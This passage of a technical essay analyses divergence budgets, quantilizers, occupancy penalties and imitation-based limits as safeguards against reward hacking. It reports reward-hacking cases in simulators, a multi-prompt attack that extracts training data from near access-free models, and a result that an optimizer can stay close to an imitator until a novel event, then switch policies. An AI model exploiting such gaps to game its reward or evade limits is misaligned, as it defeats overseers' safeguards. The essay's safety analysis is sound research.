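The allowance renewed every day and unused amounts rolled over, so a user who typed no emoji for 20 days could later send 20 emoji reports. Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit, so the total could reach 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 5,840 after a year. On the Mac version they studied, the total grew by at most 6 a day, because the feature that reported links into apps didn't appear to work there yet.

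Advanced composition wouldn't have given this design a useful privacy bound. For a year at the full allowance and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a total ε of about 3,600, which is still far too large. When each ε is 1 or 2, the positive and negative log ratios no longer come close to cancelling.

Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its privacy parameters, let users adjust them, and set sensible limits for each day and for the life of a device. They also noted that Apple removed user and device identifiers from the reports, which may reduce the practical risk by making one person's reports harder to link.

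Apple has since extended the method to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. According to its privacy notice, Apple collects this data only from people who choose to share device analytics. Its research post on Apple Intelligence gives the aim as learning overall trends without seeing data from individuals. In a passage that MacStories quotes, Apple explains that it randomly polls devices about whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. Devices sometimes answer at random, often enough that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. This protects rare phrases, but it is not a lifetime limit on what one device discloses.

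### Translating the ledger to optimization

Most parts of privacy accounting have a direct counterpart in limits on optimization.

| Privacy | Optimization |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring datasets | The optimized policy and the base policy |
| Privacy loss of all the outputs | Log ratio of a run |
| ε for one query | Per-decision limit |
| ε for all queries | Whole-run budget |
| δ | Probability that the run's log ratio exceeds the budget |
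| Filter | A rule that prevents the system from exceeding the budget |
| Odometer | A running bound on the log ratio so far |

One advantage of a filter for an optimizer over a filter for an analyst is that it doesn't have to halt the process. The system can go back to the base policy, where every log ratio is zero and further decisions use none of the budget.

*Anchored Decoding*, which keeps a strong language model close to a safe one, already works this way with its KL budget. Every token adds a fixed allowance to the budget. The method subtracts the actual KL divergence at that step and carries the rest forward, so easy passages leave more for difficult ones. If the strong model assigns the user's prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests memorized text, the balance starts below zero. While the balance is zero or below, the method samples from the safe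 model alone. Because KL budgets add up in the same simple way as Rényi budgets, the method can adjust how much divergence it allows as it goes without weakening the total bound.

### Limits in one direction and limits in both

The translation breaks down at the square-root saving. Differential privacy limits log ratios in both directions, while a quantilizer limits them only from above.

Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.99 makes 10,000 decisions, and its cutoff never splits an action. Each time, it discards the worst 1% of the base policy's choices and makes every remaining choice 1/0.99 times as likely. Every action it takes therefore has a log ratio of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01005, which is almost the same as the hospital's ε. No negative log ratios offset these, so the total after T decisions is exactly T ln(1/q), which here is about 100.5 nats.

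The negative values would have come from the discarded actions, but the quantilizer never draws those actions, and their log ratio is minus infinity. Counting them as failures in δ would require a δ of at least 0.01 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, that adds up to at least 100, which is no useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

If the log ratio must also stay above −ε, the system can no longer take all the probability it needs from a few bad actions, so it has to take a little from many. With ε = 0.01, the most extreme rule of this kind makes the better-scoring options, which hold 49.75% of the base policy's probability, about 1% more likely and the rest about 1% less likely. This is the same as the hospital's biased coin. The average log ratio per decision is 0.00005 nats, and the total over 10,000 decisions has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 5.76 nats.

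The next table compares four rules over 10,000 independent decisions, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one.

| Rule | Bound on the run's log ratio (nats) | Chance that the bound fails | Expected gain in total proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the worst 1% at each decision | 100.5 | 0 | 269 |
| Discard the worst 0.058% at each decision | 5.76 | 0 | 20 |
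| Shift 1% from the worse half to the better half at each decision | 5.76 | At most 10⁻⁶ | 80 |
| Choose one whole policy from the top 0.32% | 5.76 | 0 | 303 |

Under the same bound of 5.76 nats, the two-sided rule gains four times as much as the quantilizer applied to each decision, so the saving helps a designer who has to limit decisions one at a time. Choosing a whole policy gains even more and never exceeds its bound, but it requires a world model that can rank complete policies.

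Two-sided limits require the system to keep taking every action at least 99% as often as the base policy does, even when there is good reason to think an action is harmful. A designer can avoid this by dropping the lower limit and capping the KL divergence of each decision at 0.00005 nats, while keeping the upper limit of 0.01. Standard inequalities for random sums then give about the same total of 5.8 nats, and the system can stop taking an action completely if the base policy takes it less than about 0.005% of the time. The total stays low because the average log ratio is small, and a lower limit is only one way to keep it small.

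The average is also why stronger selection doesn't get the saving. For best-of-10 sampling with continuous scores, the log ratio averages 1.40 nats per choice, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Over 100 choices, the variation mostly cancels, so the total has a standard deviation of only 9 nats, but its average is still 140 nats.

A two-sided limit as loose as ln 10 (2.30 nats) barely helps either. It permits an average of 1.88 nats per decision. Over 100 decisions with δ = 10⁻⁶, the advanced composition formula gives 309 nats, worse than the 230 from simple addition. Privacy accounting helps when each decision departs very slightly from the base policy, but most proposals for quantilizers and best-of-n sampling involve much stronger selection.

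### How small the failure probability must be

A δ of one in a million may be acceptable for privacy, but for safety δ has to be smaller than the tolerable probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could occur in exactly the cases where the bound fails.

The two-sided rule over 10,000 decisions gives

P(event) ≤ 320p + 10⁻⁶,

where p is the event's probability over a run of the base policy, and 320 is roughly e^5.76. An accident with a base probability of one in a million has a bound of about 1 in 3,100. For an accident with a base probability of one in a trillion, the first term is negligible and the bound is one in a million, a million times the base level.

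A large reduction in δ raises the total only modestly. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the total from 5.76 to 7.93 nats and the multiplier from 320 to about 2,800. The bound for the one-in-a-trillion accident then falls to about three in a billion.

We can use the earlier reservoir example to check how loose this kind of bound is. Suppose the optimized policy raises the average hourly adjustment by 0.01 standard deviations, a fifth of the earlier drift. Its ρ is 0.00005 per adjustment, so 10,000 adjustments have the same total of 5.76 nats at δ = 10⁻⁶. The average level rises by one standard deviation, so a flood now requires a level four standard deviations above the average instead of five, and its probability goes from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 32,000. The bound is 1 in 11,000, only about three times the actual probability.

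With the original drift of 0.05, the total is 39 nats and the bound no longer rules anything out. No valid bound could rule out a flood here, since that drift causes floods half the time. Accounting for cancellation gives a more accurate bound, but a steady drift is still unsafe.

### Near access-freeness

The closest existing use of this mathematics concerns copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a work from its training data. They compared the model with a safe model that had never had access to that work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.)

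With max divergence, this is a per-decision limit like a quantilizer's, with the safe model as the base policy and copying as the hidden harm. Any event is at most 2^k times as likely as it is under the safe model. A safe model should reproduce a long work only by extraordinary coincidence, so the bound on copying can be tiny even if k is in the hundreds.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such models. One method splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. It then gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose each model reproduces its own memorized work half the time, and the two behave identically otherwise. The combined model never reproduces either work, and its max divergence from each model is only 1 bit.

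They tested a variant on an image generator that had memorized two pictures. The program discarded and redrew any image whose log ratio exceeded 500 bits. It rejected 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 they then sampled copied either picture.

Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness limits the log ratio in only one direction and applies to each output instead of the trained model. A model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues considered this acceptable because copyright concerns what a model produces, and a few leaked bits don't amount to a copy.

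But a user can send more than one prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proved that near access-free models can let a user copy the training data word for word. The safe model in the proof produces random bits, so it can't contain anyone's work. When the limit k is 1 or more, Cohen's model answers prompt number i with k bits of the training data, starting from position i. The safe model would produce those bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the log ratio is exactly k and Cohen's model is within its limit on every prompt. A user who knows nothing about the data can then recover all of it by asking for one k-bit block after another.

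A smaller limit slows the user down without stopping them. When k is below 1, Cohen's model answers by flipping a coin that is slightly biased according to one bit of the data. To learn that bit, the user repeats the prompt many times and takes the majority answer.

This attack also shows how much it helps to limit a model in both directions. Suppose k is 0.01 and the user wants a million bits of data with a 99% chance of getting all of them right. Cohen's coin is bounded almost equally in both directions, and the user needs about 650,000 prompts per bit. A model with the same cap but bounded only from above could signal a 1 by never giving one particular answer that the safe model gives 0.7% of the time, and a 0 by behaving like the safe model. The user would then need only about 2,700 prompts per bit.

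Cohen built these models to disprove a guarantee, and an ordinary training process wouldn't produce them. But an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi provides some evidence of a practical problem. They attacked an image generator protected by a version of the redrawing method, repeating a prompt and keeping the image closest to a target work. With the work's original caption as the prompt, the rate of copying rose from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64%. With prompts designed for the attack, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. Their version of the method differed from the published algorithm, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence of a weakness but not as proof.

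Cohen's alternative is to train the model with differential privacy. The guarantee then covers the model itself, and everything a user does with it counts as post-processing. If no protected work appears in more than one training item, the chance of copying is at most about e^ε × N × β, plus a small term for δ. N is the number of protected works that the training data draws on, and β is the chance that the same user would have copied a work using a model that had never seen it. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the bound.

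### When a budget is larger than the event is rare

A correctly summed budget can still be too large to give any protection. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) proved that if an event has probability p under the safe model, a budget of ln(1/p) nats or more gives no protection against it. This is true for every Rényi order, from KL to max divergence. Below that threshold, the choice of order matters a lot, because a KL budget of half of ln(1/p) still allows the event to happen about half the time.

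Vijayavallabh applied the threshold to *Anchored Decoding*, using 758 protected passages of 64 tokens. For the median passage, ln(1/p) was 205 nats. The method's recommended allowance of 3 nats per token gives a 200-token response a budget of 600 nats, which exceeded the threshold for every passage. The guarantee became empty before copying began. Across nine pairs of models, copying began when the allowance per token was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the protected text's own ln(1/p) per token. The accounting was correct in every run Vijayavallabh checked, but the total budget was too large.

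Choosing the best of n complete responses from the safe model uses far less of the budget, at most ln n nats per response. With 64 candidates, the limit is 4.16 nats for a response of any length. Over m prompts, the bound is m ln n, even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers.

How many prompts this total allows depends on how the harm arises, as it did for the bridge and the delivery vans. For a passage of 50 tokens, ln(1/p) had a median of 160 nats. The chance that at least one response contains the whole passage grows only in proportion to the number of prompts, and after 10,000 prompts it is still below 10⁻⁶⁰. But a user could also collect the passage in pieces across many responses. Only the total budget protects against that, and it reaches 160 nats after 38 prompts. The user could exploit the whole budget only if the model that scores the candidates cooperated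 by hiding pieces of the passage in its choices. If a company can't rule that out, the limit of 38 prompts applies to all users who might pool their results, which few public services could accept.

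## Small changes in action that lead to unfamiliar states

Taylor's bound for a sequence of independent games assumes that no choice affects a later one. In most long tasks, though, each action changes the situation in which the system takes the next. A series of actions that each look almost normal can therefore lead the system into situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Data about those situations is scarce, so the world model and the proxy are least reliable there.

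Suppose a delivery firm decides each morning whether to send a van for a brake service. The base policy is the manager's habit of sending it on a random 10% of mornings. The van makes no deliveries on a service day and the proxy is the number of deliveries, so software that takes over the decision halves the chance of a service to 5%. Skipping a service is then only 1.06 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is 0.017 nats per decision.

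Safety here depends on the van's *state*, the facts about the present that affect what happens next. In this example, the state is the number of days since the last service. Under the base policy, the van reaches 60 days only after 60 skipped mornings in a row, so it spends 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.18%, of its days at 60 or more. Under the software, the share is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, which is 26 times as much. For 90 days or more, the share is 130 times as much under the software as under the base policy.

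Shares like these make up a policy's *occupancy measure*, which gives the fraction of time the policy spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. Much of the literature weights early steps more heavily, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t).

With γ = 0.99, most of the weight falls on roughly the first hundred steps. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of μ(s, a) times the reward for that pair, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward.

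Limits on actions and limits on occupancy can rank policies in opposite orders. The table adds a second rule for the van. This rule never books a service in the first 15 days after the last one, then books at the manager's rate of 10% a day.

| Rule | Mornings with a service | Average KL per decision (nats) | Days at 60 or more since a service | Largest ratio for any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
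| Manager's habit | 10% | 0 | 0.18% | 1 |
| Half the usual chance every day | 5% | 0.017 | 4.6% | Unlimited |
| None for 15 days, then the usual chance | 4% | 0.063 | 0.35% | 1.94 |

The second rule departs further from the manager's decisions and books fewer services, yet no state becomes even twice as common. It skips services only on days when the brakes are fresh. The chi-squared divergence between its occupancy measure and the manager's is 0.33, compared with infinity for the halving rule.

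The divergence between occupancy measures also need not grow as runs get longer, unlike a run's total divergence. In the reservoir example with hourly corrections, the total KL divergence grows with every adjustment, but the KL divergence between the two long-run distributions of the water level stays at 0.25 nats. However, an occupancy measure ignores how visits combine. The state would have to include a count of crossings to cover the bridge example, and every earlier trade to cover Taylor's share-trading example.

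### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

Researchers first studied this feedback in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the system will face the same kind of examples it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a copied policy influences its own future inputs, and derived a bound on how far it can fall short of the expert. The bound grows with the square of the task's length.

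A simple case shows why the loss can grow with roughly the square of the task's length. Suppose a driver trained by imitation has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake takes it onto unfamiliar roads, where it loses one unit at that step and every later one. A longer task gives it more chances to make that first mistake and more steps on which to lose units afterward. The expected loss is 4.9 units over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000, which is 75 times as much for a task ten times as long. If the driver recovered immediately from each mistake, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1.

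One remedy is to train on the states that the learner reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents an iterative method in which the expert labels the states that the learner's own mistakes produce. With this method, when a single bad action is easy to recover from, the bound on the learner's total error grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

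Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that learning from recorded demonstrations alone can avoid quadratic growth in the shortfall. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. When the expert never randomizes and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, this training limits the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert during a run, so the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the run's length. When the expert randomizes, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

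Some limits restrict how far an optimizer can move from a base policy, which designers often obtain by imitating human behaviour. If that base policy slowly drifts into states people avoid, it is a poor reference, and an optimizer that stays close to it will drift too.

Errors in a world model compound in the same way. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, converts the error of one-step predictions into an error in long-run value. Let ε(s, a) be the largest amount by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Now imagine running the model and the real process side by side under the same policy. If they agree so far, they can be made to agree at the next step too with probability at least 1 − ε(s, a). Once they part, the model may be wrong about every later reward. Adding up the chance of parting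 at each step, multiplied by the discounted reward still to come, gives

|predicted value − true value| ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × E_μ[ε(s, a)].

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 9,900 and the largest possible total reward is 100. An average one-step error of 0.0001 could therefore shift the predicted total by almost 1.

The average in this bound uses the occupancy measure μ of the policy the system will follow. A developer who tests the model on data from the base policy measures a different average. Suppose the van's model is perfect up to 60 days after a service and useless from then on. Its average error is 0.0018 under the manager's habit and 0.046 once the software halves the chance of a service. If a cap on occupancy ratios keeps every state-action pair from becoming more than c times as common, the average error can't rise by more than a factor of c.

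### A lower bound on true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based a guarantee on occupancy measures. They reason that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the real goal under familiar behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed usually goes with shorter journeys. They therefore assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulator, an optimizer raised average speed by having its cars block the on-ramps, which left the drivers behind them stuck.

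Write χ² for the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, and σ for the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. For every policy that avoids states and actions the base policy never visits,

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations above its average under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. Designers can therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training. If the penalized score is above the base policy's, the true reward has risen as well.

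The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ² standard deviations, so the guarantee is positive only for a policy that achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain its divergence allows. This is 60% for r = 0.8, 87% for r = 0.5 and 95% for r = 0.3. With a weak proxy, almost all of the movement away from the base policy has to go towards raising the proxy score. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases in which a better policy exists but no policy has a positive bound, so the penalty can prevent reward hacking without allowing any improvement.

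Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case under the same assumption. With gains in standard deviations and g for the proxy gain, the true gain is at least

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

This is a sharper estimate of how much a policy gains or loses. But like the earlier bound, it is positive exactly when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so both formulas guarantee improvement for the same policies.

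### Why a penalty on actions can fail

Developers who train language models usually penalize divergence between action distributions, which is much easier to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their theorem covers KL, chi-squared and every other *f-divergence* (a measure that averages some function of the probability ratio). It also holds if the designer applies any increasing function to the average divergence.

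The proof uses four states. The system never leaves the first two, which are there only to give the proxy the right correlation. In the third state it can stay or move to the fourth, and it can never return from the fourth. The true reward is higher in the third state and the proxy is higher in the fourth. The base policy leaves the third state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy doubles that probability. The table gives the shares of time for r = 0.5 and γ = 0.999.

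| State | True reward | Proxy | Share under the base policy | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

The new policy raises the average proxy from 0 to 0.083 and lowers the average true reward from 0 to −0.083. In the third state it raises an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.002, so the average KL divergence between action distributions is only 0.00003 nats per step. As γ approaches 1, the divergence shrinks towards zero but the loss of true reward doesn't. The harmful policy therefore looks like an improvement under any penalty weight if γ is close enough to 1.

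An occupancy penalty rules out this change. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.028, so the required deduction is √(0.75 × 0.028), or 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain of 0.083. The exact formula of Liu and colleagues gives a worst case of −0.083, which equals the actual loss, so the loss in this small example is as large as the correlation allows.

The theorem depends on averaging the action divergence over time. The discounted total in this example is 0.032 nats, and it stays near that value as γ approaches 1. By the chain rule, this total is also an upper bound on the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. Capping the total divergence therefore restricts which states a system reaches, whereas keeping the average per step small does not.

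For language models that give one response to one prompt, action and occupancy penalties are the same, because the response can't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the KL versions are also equal when each token counts as an action, provided the designer sums the divergences instead of averaging them. They expected the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

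### The glucose experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the system reads glucose levels and gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy trained on this proxy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy in every dose while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

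The table compares the true reward in this simulator with results from the traffic simulator and a pandemic simulator, where the task is to set lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out political costs. Each figure is the median of five training runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
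| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the collapse but gave no improvement over the base policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty gave 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The KL occupancy penalty did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from measuring occupancy rather than the choice of chi-squared. In traffic, penalties on actions worked nearly as well as penalties on occupancy, so the advantage of occupancy penalties depends on the task.

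For every method, the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer can't observe in practice. This strengthens the evidence against action penalties, because they failed in the glucose task at every weight Laidlaw and colleagues tried. It also makes occupancy penalties look easier to use successfully than they would be. Liu and colleagues raised this problem and instead chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case result.

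Occupancy also can't be calculated directly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its output to estimate the log ratio. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained, and that the optimized policy still visited states the base policy never did. Training the network more greatly reduced those visits. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues' own networks detected no such visits for any policy, but they suggested that the networks might have missed rare events. This is a serious gap for safety, because a limit on occupancy matters most in rare states.

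### Quantilal control

Chi-squared penalties protect an average reward. *Quantilal control* extends the quantilizer's stronger guarantee, a bound on any hidden cost, to tasks in which actions change the state. It assumes finitely many states, known transition probabilities, and a known reward R(s) for each state. The hidden cost C(s) also depends only on the current state, is never negative, and averages at most 1 under the base policy.

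The designer wants the policy with the best guaranteed value of reward minus η times hidden cost, where η sets how much the cost matters. For a given policy, the worst possible cost function puts everything on one state, the one whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. If that state has share μ_b under the base policy, a cost of 1/μ_b there uses up the whole allowance. The optimized policy then pays exactly the ratio of the two shares. The largest such ratio is the exponential of the max divergence D between the occupancy measures, so the problem becomes

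maximize E_μ[R] − η e^D.

In the van example, the rule that halves the chance of a service has an infinite e^D, so no positive η would allow it. The rule that waits 15 days has an e^D of 1.94, so any hidden cost that depends only on the age of the brakes can at most roughly double, even if nobody knows at what age the brakes fail.

A computer can solve this problem in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With the occupancy shares as the unknowns, the problem is a *linear program*, which well-known algorithms solve efficiently. The rule that time spent in a state must match the flow into it is a linear equation. Requiring every state's share to be at most c times its base share gives a set of linear inequalities, and the objective, reward minus ηc, is also linear. With geometric discounting, at least one best policy depends only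 on the current state, although it may have to randomize, which an ordinary maximizer never needs to do.

The assumptions require the world model to be exactly right about how states follow one another, which is often in doubt. The hidden cost must also be a sum over time of costs that each depend on a single state. Designers can add history to the state to cover harmful patterns, but the number of states then becomes enormous. The share-trading example would need more than 2^1,000,000 states, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states would be useless.

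### Randomizing over where to end up

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) does not use a trusted base policy. It assumes that at most k of the n states are *corrupt*, meaning that the observed reward there differs from the true one. In the simplest version, the system explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. This requires that the system can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that good states are plentiful. With the best threshold, its long-run shortfall per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/n))², on a scale from 0 to 1. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, a maximizer can fall short by almost 1.

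Randomizing over single actions gives no such protection. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that appears slightly better. A system that adds randomness to each action spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can also fail, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

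The general version of the method therefore groups states so that the policies it samples get their reward from different places. It works for *unichain* problems, in which the long-run share of time that a fixed policy spends in each state doesn't depend on where it started. This is a form of ergodicity, and it excludes tasks where an early mistake permanently rules out some futures. Quantilal control doesn't require this, because the limit restricts the share of a permanent trap as it does for any other state. The general method is also impractical, as it needs an estimate for every fixed policy, and its bound becomes weak when the system must travel between rewarding states.

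Experiments on a small grid illustrate the simple version. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four good tiles gave 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the randomizing system earned up to 0.77. With one good tile, the randomizing system's best result was 0.38. Results varied widely between runs because the system makes one random choice and keeps it.

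### When no penalty weight works

Even with better measurement, occupancy limits could also restrict good new strategies, since these may take a system as far from the base policy as harmful ones do. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether an occupancy penalty could distinguish good strategies from harmful ones in four small grid games. For each game, they trained a safe reference policy in a version without the loophole, a second policy on the flawed proxy, and a third on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy above the other two.

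There may be no penalty weight at which the good policy beats both the reference and the hack. Suppose the reference scores 10 on the proxy, the good policy scores 12 at a divergence of 1, and the hack scores 30 at a divergence of 3. The good policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 2, and it beats the hack only if the weight is above 9.

Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test for ten training runs per game, with two ways of adding randomness to the policies. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one weight worked.

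| Game | Softmax, chi-squared | Softmax, KL | Occasional random moves, chi-squared | Occasional random moves, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No weight worked in Rocks and Diamonds, where the system should collect diamonds but can flip a switch that makes each rock worth ten times as much as a diamond on the proxy. The other results depend heavily on how the policies randomize, so they are weaker evidence about occupancy limits in general.

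The test is also strict. It compares three finished policies and requires the best one to win, although a penalty could still lead training to a safe policy between the reference and the best. Laidlaw and colleagues found such an improvement in their tomato-watering game, where a chi-squared occupancy penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. The test's results don't contradict their theorem, which protects against doing worse than the base policy but doesn't guarantee reaching the best one. But the results show that a penalty strong enough to stop a very high-reward hack can also rule out the improvement the designer wanted.

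In Opryshko and colleagues' alternative, the system checks each new piece of experience before learning from it. It forecasts how its policy would develop with and without that experience, scores both forecasts with its current estimate of long-run reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four games and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of hacking, and in Tomato Watering it also needed a world model that stayed accurate despite the game's misleading observations. If the system's estimates of true long-run reward are always within ε, accepting a piece of experience lowers that reward by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This bound again applies to a single decision, and a long training run contains many thousands of them.

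## How an optimizer spends a budget set for the whole run

A whole-run budget caps the sum of the divergences at all decisions, but the system can use most of it on a few decisions. The effect then depends on whether earlier decisions affect later ones under the base policy.

Suppose the delivery firm's drivers take the riverside lane on 5% of trips. Every driver might take it on a random 5% of days, or 5% of drivers might take it every day and the others never, with the base policy picking one driver at random for the whole run. In both cases, the chance of taking the lane on any given day is 5%. If each day's choice is independent, software that always takes the lane uses ln 20, or 3.0 nats, of its budget every day, which comes to 300 nats over 100 days. If drivers have fixed habits, the software uses 3.0 nats on the first day and none afterwards, because a driver who took the lane on the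 first day would take it on every later day. The total is then 3.0 nats whether the run lasts 100 days or 10,000.

The earlier calculation assumed independent scores. Under that assumption, a system with a fixed total budget does little more than imitate the base policy on a very long run. This result doesn't hold for a base policy with habits, because its scores are not independent.

The budget's guarantee still holds here. It protects against events that are rare under the base policy, and taking the lane every day is not rare, since 5% of drivers do it. A problem arises when the base policy is a learned imitation of people, which may give some probability to patterns that no person would follow.

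### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models seldom have a trusted policy to measure from. They usually measure from a base model, which they trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, asked whether a system that stays close to such a predictor also stays close to the people it predicts. (This is Michael Cohen, not the Cohen who wrote about near access-freeness.)

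Safety depends on the KL divergence of the optimized system from people, which is an average over what the system does. Training a predictor instead reduces the divergence of people from the imitator, which is an average over what people do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of people from the imitator is 0.01 nats. A system that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its budget, but its divergence from people is infinite.

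The main theorem concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which starts with many candidate programs that might describe human behaviour, gives more weight to those that predict the data well, and uses the weighted average of their predictions. The theorem uses an idealized version, Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable candidate and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The *complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x.

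In words, the first time any simple event happens, some policy can achieve a nearly perfect proxy score for the rest of the run while staying within a modest total KL divergence of the imitator. In symbols, let ξ be the imitator, U the proxy, E the event, h the history up to that point, and v any value below the best achievable one. Some policy π then has a value above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)) + d.

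The third term is the length of a number that the policy's search procedure needs as a target. The constant d covers the code for the search itself. The preprint's proof supports this bound, although the preprint states one about twice as large. The length of the run doesn't appear in the bound.

The proof takes any program in the imitator's collection and adds an instruction to behave as before until E happens, then search for a policy that scores above v and follow it. This adds at most Δ bits, so the new program's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data seen before then cannot change their relative weights. Applying this to every program shows that at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict a switch to the high-scoring policy as soon as E happens. The imitator therefore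 gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

This last step limits both the largest log ratio and the average, so max divergence gives no extra protection here, even though it was much stricter than KL for rare events.

Nobody knows how large Δ would be for a real system. If it were 1,000 bits, the switch would use at most 693 nats, slightly more than *Anchored Decoding* recommends for one 200-token response. Over a run of a million decisions, that averages 0.0007 nats per decision.

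### Why more training data barely helps

The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, so the better predictions a Bayesian imitator makes in familiar situations with more data don't by themselves support a larger budget. More data only uses up simple events, which makes the simplest event that has never happened before slightly more complex. Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life, and note that self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

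A system can also imitate the base policy until something new happens, saving its whole budget for when it switches to a different policy.

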